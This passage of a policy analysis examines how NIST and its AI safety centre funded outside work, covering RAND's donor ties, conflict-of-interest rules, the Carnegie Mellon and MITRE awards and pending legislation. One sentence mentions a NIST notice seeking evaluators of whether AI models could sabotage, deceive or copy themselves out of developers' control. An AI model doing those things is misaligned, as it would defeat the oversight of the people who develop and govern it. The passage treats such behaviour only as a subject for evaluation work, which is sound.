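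The usual defence, which even the Washington Examiner's critical article acknowledges, is that donors support people who already agree with them. That fits Matheny well, since he didn't need to be paid to worry about AI. In 2017, six years before the gifts, he told an effective altruism forum about the "low-hanging fruit within government positions" that he thought its members should pursue. He added that they could also influence the government from outside, as contractors or at think tanks. CSET, the centre he founded at Georgetown, received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021.

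But money can shape research without changing anyone's opinion. If a donor pays for ten researchers at a think tank to study biological weapons and none to study biased hiring software, the think tank will soon have expertise in biological weapons. A government agency looking for experts will find them there. Even if the researchers are honest, the agency will hear more about biological weapons than about biased hiring software.

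RAND told Fox News that existential threat is "not the lens" through which it looks at AI, and that its researchers study opportunities as well as threats. Its experiment on biological attacks had a negative result, which shows that its researchers could reach conclusions a donor worried about AI might not expect. The result is weaker evidence of how RAND chose what to study.

Open Philanthropy gave Matheny discretion over its gifts and did not approve each project, so it had less control than a client who commissions a report. But it could see what he did with one gift before deciding on the next, which would have given anyone in his place some reason to keep the donor happy. It continued giving into 2025.

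It also makes the money harder for outsiders to follow. Open Philanthropy explained an earlier grant to RAND in much more detail. In 2014 the state of Vermont ordered a study of marijuana legalisation but set aside no money for it. State officials found $20,000, RAND estimated that a useful study would cost at least $123,000, and Good Ventures paid the remaining $103,000. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* explains the reasons for the grant, what might go wrong and who else could have done the work, and notes that RAND's rates seemed fairly high. The 2023 gifts were more than 150 times as large in total, and Open Philanthropy explained each in a paragraph or two.

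Vermont's case also shows that RAND's relationship with this donor long predates Matheny and the recent interest in AI. In both cases a government had created a task without paying for it. Private funding determined who did Vermont's study, and it had helped to build the team that NIST reportedly wanted in 2023. NIST could have limited this influence by defining the questions itself and funding some people outside this circle. RAND could say that it was working on the government's priorities, since the executive order had already named biosecurity and cybersecurity as areas for testing. That defence is weaker than it would normally be because RAND had helped to draft those priorities.

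### Was RAND to be paid under an order it had helped to write?

RAND's help with the order is well documented, but nothing connects that help with the planned award. If RAND's staff had wanted to create work for themselves, they could have asked that the order commission a study from RAND, as it did from the National Academies. The summaries of Politico's article also connect RAND mainly with the order's reporting requirements for companies, which gave NIST no reason to choose RAND.

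The timing still looks bad, because NIST's staff reportedly had their two groups in mind within days of the signing. Officials may have come to know RAND's researchers during the drafting and thought of them first when they needed help, but favouritism usually works that way too, and it doesn't require bad faith.

Hiday's argument that sharing expertise with policymakers is RAND's job is a good defence of its role in drafting the order. Few people in 2023 understood both AI models and biological weapons. If advising the government disqualified them from later research, officials would get worse advice or worse research. But a competition for the money would not have disqualified RAND, which could have advised on the order and then applied with everyone else.

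This is why the lack of a competition mattered more for RAND than it would have for a university department that had no part in the order. The lawmakers did not make this argument, though it was probably the best one they could have made. They may not have known the details, because Politico's article about the order came out a day after they sent the letter.

### What would the rules have caught?

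None of these connections would have barred RAND from a grant under the general research notice from NIST. Anthropic itself could have applied.

Federal conflict-of-interest law is strictest for the government's own employees, who commit a crime if they take part in a decision that affects their own finances or those of an organisation they serve as a director or trustee. Paul Christiano, another of Anthropic's initial trustees, became subject to that law when he joined the AI Safety Institute as its head of AI safety in April 2024, and he left the Trust to take the job. Matheny was not a federal employee, so the law did not require him to leave the Trust.

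Applicants for research grants have to disclose each lead researcher's current and pending support, which means the other projects the researcher is working on or has applied for, who is funding them, and how much time each will take. The government uses this information mainly to avoid paying twice for the same work and to find researchers who have promised more time than they have or have not disclosed foreign funding.

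Suppose RAND had applied with a biologist who spent half the year on a project paid for by Matheny's research fund. The biologist would have had to list the project, but might have named RAND as the source of the money, since Open Philanthropy had given it to RAND as a gift. Matheny would have filled in a form only if he was going to work on the study. A NIST reviewer could therefore have read the whole application without learning about the $16 million or the seat on Anthropic's Trust.

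Government-wide grant rules also require recipients to disclose potential conflicts of interest in writing, but leave the details to each agency's policy. Such policies deal most easily with a researcher who owns shares in a company affected by the study. They are less useful when a donor has strong views or a chief executive has a duty to an outside body.

Reviewers normally sign an agreement that they have no conflict of interest with the applications they score. That should exclude anyone on RAND's payroll. It would probably not exclude a university scientist whose laboratory depended on Open Philanthropy, even though that scientist might share most of RAND's assumptions because the field has so few large donors. It also would not cover the NIST employee who first suggested RAND, unless that person was also a reviewer.

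The rules for contracts go further because they cover organisations as well as individuals. A contracting officer has to look for anything that might impair a contractor's objectivity, and a company that helps to write the specification for a competed contract generally cannot bid for the work. Even this restriction would probably not have stopped RAND, because a presidential order is not a contract specification and there is an exception for sole-source contracts, which are awarded without competition.

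If NIST had instead funded the work through one of RAND's federally sponsored research centres, it would have had the strongest formal protection. Those centres must be free from organisational conflicts of interest and must disclose their affairs fully to their sponsoring agency. But the disclosures would have gone to that agency, and NIST would have had to ask for them.

NIST could have filled most of these gaps by asking both groups to name any donor who had given more than, say, $1 million for work on the same subject, and any senior manager with a role at an AI company. It could then have published the answers with the award. RAND would have had little to lose, since most of the facts were already public.

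### The National Science Foundation's approach

Open Philanthropy's money also reached AI safety researchers through the government. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, reportedly accepted money from Open Philanthropy for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme that supports research on the safety of machine-learning systems. The programme reportedly chose its projects by open competition.

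In one respect this gave the donor more influence than its gifts to RAND did, because the donor helped to pay for a government research programme directly. But in an open competition, applicants know who is paying and what the reviewers want, and sceptics of Open Philanthropy's views can apply on the same terms as admirers. How well this works depends on the agreement between the two funders, especially on whether the donor can see or rank the proposals. Helping to choose the subject gives a donor some influence over which risks researchers study. If it also helps to choose the winners, it has nearly as much power as if it had made the grants itself.

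Under NIST's reported plan, by contrast, the money would have been entirely public, so no donor would have had a formal say in the research. But NIST would have picked the recipients privately, and one of them, RAND, reportedly had a large private donor with strong views on the same subject. A competition would not have removed that donor's influence on what RAND knew or cared about, but it would have let researchers with other backers, or none, show NIST what they could do.

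## How has NIST paid for outside AI work since the letter?

Since December 2023, NIST has opened most of its awards for outside AI work to competition. It advertised for organisations to write tests of chemical and biological danger, and took bids for a set of cybersecurity tests. Carnegie Mellon University received $6 million through NIST's general research notice. The largest award, $20 million, went to the nonprofit MITRE Corporation, apparently without a new competition.

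| Recipient and work | Value | Public notice beforehand | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon, a centre for AI measurement (September 2024) | $6 million | The general research notice | Could apply; number unknown |
| Five organisations, chemical and biological tests (August 2025) | Up to $3 million in total | Yes, on SAM.gov | Could bid; number unknown |
| Analygence, cybersecurity tests (September 2025) | Up to $2.1 million | Not needed; an order under an existing contract | Two bids, from small businesses only |
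| MITRE, two AI centres (September 2025, announced in December) | $20 million | None found | None known for the orders; three bids for the 2014 contract |

### Carnegie Mellon's grant

On 24 September 2024, nine months after the letter, NIST announced the grant for a research centre on Carnegie Mellon's campus in Pittsburgh. The centre was to develop ways of testing modern AI and help developers use them. HigherGov's *CMU/NIST AI Measurement Science & Engineering Cooperative Research Center* lists the planned work, including a taxonomy of threats to large language models, a set of attacks for testing new models, and better measures of how well models withstand attacks in practice. The researchers also planned to develop richer definitions of "alignment" and "correctness". The six lawmakers had complained that AI safety researchers disagreed about basic terms, but neither NIST nor the university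 linked this work to the letter.

Other organisations could have applied for the money. HigherGov and NIST's announcement both place the grant under the Measurement Science and Engineering programme, a year-round programme in which at least three reviewers score each application. There is no public record of how many others applied, what Carnegie Mellon scored, or whether NIST had asked it to apply.

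The size of the grant raises some doubt about how open the competition was in practice. In the 2023 edition of the notice, the Information Technology Laboratory, the obvious place to send an AI proposal, offered at most $500,000 a year per project. Carnegie Mellon received $6 million for two years, six times that rate. The Associate Director for Laboratory Programs could pay up to $5 million a year, so the grant probably came through that office if the 2024 edition kept the same limits. A university team that read only the laboratory's entry would have planned a much smaller project. No separate notice inviting proposals for a centre has been found.

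Carnegie Mellon was also well placed to know what NIST wanted. The university says one of its research centres had "worked closely with NIST" on applying the AI risk framework and on guidelines for red-teaming. That experience would have been a legitimate strength in a merit review. It might also have led to conversations with NIST that other applicants never had, though there is no evidence of favouritism.

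The grant shows that NIST treated research on measuring the safety of AI models as part of its general programme by September 2024 at the latest. If the planned award to RAND was for similar research, RAND should probably have applied through the notice too.

NIST set up Carnegie Mellon's centre to support its own AI Innovation Lab, which works on fundamental measurement research and guidelines. The centre was not meant specifically for the AI Safety Institute, so it did not replace the planned awards. The grant was due to end on 1 October 2026.

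### Tests for dangerous capabilities

The institute's later contracts are closer in subject to the RAND report that the lawmakers criticised. In May 2025 it published a notice seeking help to assess the chemical and biological capabilities of the most advanced AI models, including before their release. According to SAM Daily (2025), which reproduces the notice, NIST wanted this work "on an as needed basis".

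That August, NIST chose Battelle Memorial Institute, Deloitte Consulting, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. GovernmentContracts.us' *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) reproduces the award notice, which shows that NIST advertised the work on SAM.gov and then used a simplified purchasing procedure. The notice doesn't give the number of bidders or their scores. RAND was not among the five, and there is no public sign of whether it bid.

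The five received basic ordering agreements, which set the terms for future orders but do not guarantee any. The first period ran for a year from 18 August 2025, and NIST could extend the arrangement by up to four years. The $3 million ceiling would only just cover one biological attack study ten times the size of RAND's. All five share that ceiling, so some may receive very little.

NIST ordered the cybersecurity tests through an umbrella contract it already had. Analygence, a small business, won an order worth up to $2.1 million to develop tasks that measure what frontier models can do in cybersecurity. HigherGov's *1333ND24DNB770002-1333ND25FNB100145* (2025) shows that NIST limited the competition to small businesses and received two bids. That limit excluded RAND and university laboratories.

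NIST has also published notices about AI work it might pay for. In one, it asked who could evaluate whether AI models can help with or automate AI research, including by sabotage, deception or copying themselves out of their developers' control, and said a competitive procurement might follow. In another, it sought companies to host AI models with publicly available weights so that it could test them, as MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* reports.

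Such notices give outsiders the early warning that the lawmakers found missing in 2023. No source attributes the change to the letter, and NIST may simply have been following ordinary purchasing practice. Here it was buying services by contract, and federal rules generally require an agency to research the market before it buys.

The institute, renamed CAISI in 2025, also continues to work with outsiders without paying them. NIST lists a CRADA with OpenMined, a nonprofit. SecureBio, one of the five organisations chosen in 2025, is also on NIST's list of partners with CRADAs or data agreements.

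By November 2026 the centre was writing guidance on experiments like RAND's. It released draft practices for measuring "uplift", the extra ability people get from using AI, and invited comments until 22 February 2027. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which announced the draft, uses "SI" ("super intelligence") where NIST would previously have written "AI". Anyone can criticise the draft methods before NIST settles on them, which gives outsiders some protection against weak research, whoever NIST hires.

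### MITRE's two centres

On 22 December 2025 NIST announced that it was "investing $20 million" in two AI centres with MITRE. One would help American manufacturers use AI, and the other would protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. MITRE (2025) said it would operate both. In the announcement, NIST did not mention a competition or explain why it had chosen MITRE.

NIST had placed the orders about three months earlier. HigherGov's *DOCSB134114CQ0010-1333ND25FNB770170* (2025), last changed on 19 September, shows a $9.885 million order for the infrastructure centre. Starbridge, another commercial database of government purchases, lists an order for AI and manufacturing productivity that took effect on 11 September, but doesn't give its value. If the two orders account for the whole award, the second was worth about $10.1 million.

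The record for the infrastructure order lists it as "full and open competition" but gives the number of bidders as "not applicable". The order probably inherited the first label from its parent contract, which MITRE won in September 2014. That contract was to run a new federally funded research and development centre supporting NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, and NIST received three bids for it, according to HigherGov's *DOCSB134114CQ0010*. NIST could originally place orders until 2019 but later extended the period to 2029. The contract has a ceiling of $5 billion, of which NIST had used about 5 per cent by March 2025.

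NIST did hold a competition, but it was held eleven years earlier and was for a cybersecurity centre. Universities and companies that had become good at AI since then had no chance to bid for the infrastructure order.

The manufacturing centre is harder to fit under the contract. In 2014, NIST described the contract work as research, engineering and technical support for the cybersecurity centre, along with running its operations and facilities. Starbridge lists the 2025 order as "AI manufacturing productivity cybersecurity support services". But by August 2026 the manufacturing centre had started a project to use AI to increase drone production tenfold in two years, for civilian and military customers.

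An agency cannot use an existing contract to buy work outside that contract's scope. If NIST placed the manufacturing order under the 2014 contract, it would have needed to show that a contract to support a cybersecurity centre covered helping to make drones. The contract's wording may be broad enough, and factories do need protection from hackers. Nobody appears to have challenged the order, but NIST should publish its reasoning, especially since it announced the centre mainly as a way to raise productivity.

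There is a good case for going to MITRE directly. Agencies sponsor research centres so that they can give long-term work to an organisation they know. NIST sponsors this one, so MITRE has to make its conflict-of-interest disclosures directly to NIST. MITRE could also bring its AI laboratory and its public tools for studying cyberattacks. A new competition would have taken time and might have produced the same winner, though the 2014 contest had attracted two other bidders.

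NIST's December announcement also shows that the agency could run a competition for a large AI project. NIST expected to name the operator of an AI manufacturing institute soon, and the institute would receive up to $70 million from NIST over five years and at least as much from other sources. The winner would be chosen from applicants who responded to a July 2024 notice, according to King & Spalding's *NIST Establishes AI Centers to Advance U.S. Manufacturing Productivity* (2026).

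In August 2026 NIST described both MITRE centres as "two-year sprints" and made them part of the Genesis Mission, a White House programme to speed up science with AI. The infrastructure centre would develop AI agents to find and address cyberthreats in systems such as power grids, water plants and hospitals. NIST gave targets but reported no results. HigherGov lists the infrastructure order as lasting only one year, until 29 October 2026, so a second year would require an extension or another order.

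Gary Barlet of the cybersecurity company Illumio said in CyberScoop's *NIST, MITRE announce $20 million research effort on AI cybersecurity* that technologists too often build such centres for other technologists and leave out the people who run power and water systems. NIST could have held a competition and asked applicants to show how they would involve those people. MITRE said it would work with industry partners.

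NIST made the MITRE award without a new announcement inviting applicants or a new competition, two omissions that the lawmakers had objected to in 2023. The award was legally very different from the RAND plan, because NIST ordered the work from a research centre that it already sponsored. The work was also mainly about using AI in industry, so the lawmakers' criticism of AI safety research does not apply to most of it. The House Science Committee does not appear to have objected publicly to the award.

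### The centre's own money and staff

CAISI has had much less money than one might expect from these awards. In fiscal 2024 Congress let NIST move up to $10 million of its existing research funds to the institute. In fiscal 2025 the government operated under a law that mostly continued the previous year's spending. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress again provided "up to $10 million" for fiscal 2026. These amounts were upper limits, so NIST could have spent less.

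The MITRE award was twice the centre's maximum for a year, and the infrastructure order alone was almost equal to it. NIST said it would use "existing resources" for the MITRE centres, but did not say which part of its budget the money would come from. NIST evidently had several million dollars for outside AI work in some years, even though its own AI testing unit had little.

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and CAISI. They put NIST's fiscal 2026 appropriation at $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which CAISI had $10 million, or less than a fifth. Carnegie Mellon, which signed the letter, already had a NIST grant and could hope for another. The letter did not mention this, although its figures do not depend on the university's impartiality.

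Jay Obernolte, one of the Republicans who signed the 2023 letter, introduced a bill on 18 June 2026 to give the centre a firmer legal basis. Four other members joined him, including Valerie Foushee, a Democrat who had also signed the letter, and Brian Babin, who now chaired the committee. U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish the centre by statute, so that an administration could no longer abolish it by reorganising NIST. The committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June.

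The version prepared for that meeting, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would have the centre test American and foreign models, assess security risks and help NIST's laboratories write voluntary standards. The centre could make agreements with companies for classified testing but could not regulate them. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice what the centre could receive in 2026. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, and the law authorising the centre would expire five years after enactment.

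The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary hire up to 15 scientific and technical experts outside the normal civil service rules, at salaries up to the vice president's. The secretary could appoint as many other employees to the centre as necessary. The special pay would probably matter most for the people NIST finds hardest to hire, because experts who can test frontier AI models can earn far more at the companies that build them.

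Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities, Roll Call reports. He proposed an amendment for $100 million a year, then withdrew it and acknowledged that nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the limit of 15 experts. Babin supported more money but did not want the figure to endanger the bill. That month, Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had also put forward a broader draft bill authorising $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop.

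By early December 2026 there was no sign that the full House had voted on Obernolte's bill. Unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it. No final fiscal 2027 funding figure for the centre could be found either, although that fiscal year began on 1 October. Its latest confirmed funding is the "up to $10 million" for 2026.

### Did the committee's concern last?

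The June version of Obernolte and Foushee's bill would not write the 2023 letter's demands into law. It has no special rules for outside awards, so it would not require the centre to announce research grants, hold competitions for them or disclose a recipient's private donors. The general rules on grants and contracts would still apply, including the exceptions that let an agency avoid a competition.

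A few provisions partly address the letter's concerns. The centre would have to publish its work in accordance with NIST's internal review procedures, as far as its director considered this practicable and appropriate. Each year, the Commerce Secretary would send the House and Senate committees the centre's budget, goals and measures of progress. The budget could show that the centre was spending more on outside research, but the secretary would not have to list the recipients or explain how NIST chose them.

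A Senate bill would go further in controlling outsiders who work at the agency. According to Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), it would set research security rules for temporary fellows from outside the federal government and require reports and audits by government watchdogs. These provisions cover people NIST brings in, not how it picks an organisation such as RAND or MITRE for paid research.

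The clearest sign of continuing concern about NIST's awards came from two Democrats who had signed the 2023 letter. On 17 December 2025, Zoe Lofgren and Haley Stevens wrote to NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, after NIST cancelled its award for SMART USA, an institute that was developing digital models of semiconductor manufacturing. They described the original selection as "methodical, fair, and competitive" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2025).

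NIST published a notice of funding opportunity in May 2024 and held a competition in two main phases. It began negotiating with the likely winner in November and made the award to the Semiconductor Research Corporation, a nonprofit consortium, in January 2025. Lofgren and Stevens said outsiders had complained mainly that the process took too long. It took about eight months, nearly as long as NIST was given in 2023 to write its AI testing guidelines.

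In 2023 Lofgren and Stevens asked how NIST chose the recipients of its planned AI awards. This time they asked why it had ended an award after choosing the recipient properly, and whether the recipient could appeal. They also asked whether NIST had assessed the damage to its reputation, and warned that few companies would want to work with an organisation that "cancels its obligations on a whim". That warning is serious for competitions, because applicants spend months preparing proposals in the expectation that the winner will get the money.

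The two Democrats also objected to a newer NIST funding model, under which semiconductor companies could get research money in exchange for intellectual property and shares. They argued that this might suit startups but would discourage established companies. NIST had announced that programme publicly, so their concerns went beyond openness. They asked for a briefing and a written response by 15 January 2025, evidently meaning 2026. No public answer from NIST has been found.

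Two years later, Lofgren and Stevens were still questioning NIST about its outside awards. But no Republican signed their new letter, which did not concern AI safety or mention the 2023 complaint. The letter came five days before NIST announced the MITRE centres, so nothing can be inferred from its not mentioning them. The two parties have not visibly renewed their joint objection to awards without a competition.

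### The White House proposal on peer review

The White House budget office (OMB) proposed a bigger change on 29 May 2026, a rule that would require administration appointees to review every discretionary federal award before an agency issued it. This would include research grants like Carnegie Mellon's. Taylor and Zhang (2026) report in *FYI science policy news* that agencies could still use peer review, which NIST calls merit review, as long as the results "remain advisory".

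NIST's reviewers did not make the final decision even under the old system. But under the proposed rule, political appointees would have to "use their independent judgment" and not routinely defer to others' recommendations. An application that scored 28 points out of 30 could fail because an appointee decided it did not "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities".

In the 2023 letter, lawmakers asked NIST to focus more on scientific merit. Under OMB's proposal, the strongest research would be less certain to win funding, even in an open competition. Supporters could reasonably answer that elected governments should set priorities for public money, and that expert reviewers have their own biases, especially in a small field such as AI safety. But an appointee could correct for those biases by bringing in reviewers from other fields, without having the power to reject an award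 for political reasons.

Another part of the proposal, which might have been relevant to RAND, would require applicants to pass risk assessments that consider factors including their memberships and affiliations. An agency could perhaps use these assessments to ask whether a chief executive had a role at an AI company, a role that NIST's ordinary application forms might have missed. Officials could also use them to penalise organisations for their political connections.

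The rule would also let agencies end awards they considered inconsistent with their priorities, including awards already under way. That would make it easier to cancel an award the way NIST cancelled SMART USA's. The rule would encourage longer awards, to reduce the work of holding new competitions, but a longer award is worth less to a researcher if an agency can end it at any time.

OMB accepted comments on the proposed rule until 13 July 2026, and no final rule had appeared by early December. The proposal was meant to carry out President Trump's August 2025 executive order, which already gave political appointees the final say on federal grants. NIST's orders to MITRE are procurement contracts, so a rule for grants would probably not affect them.
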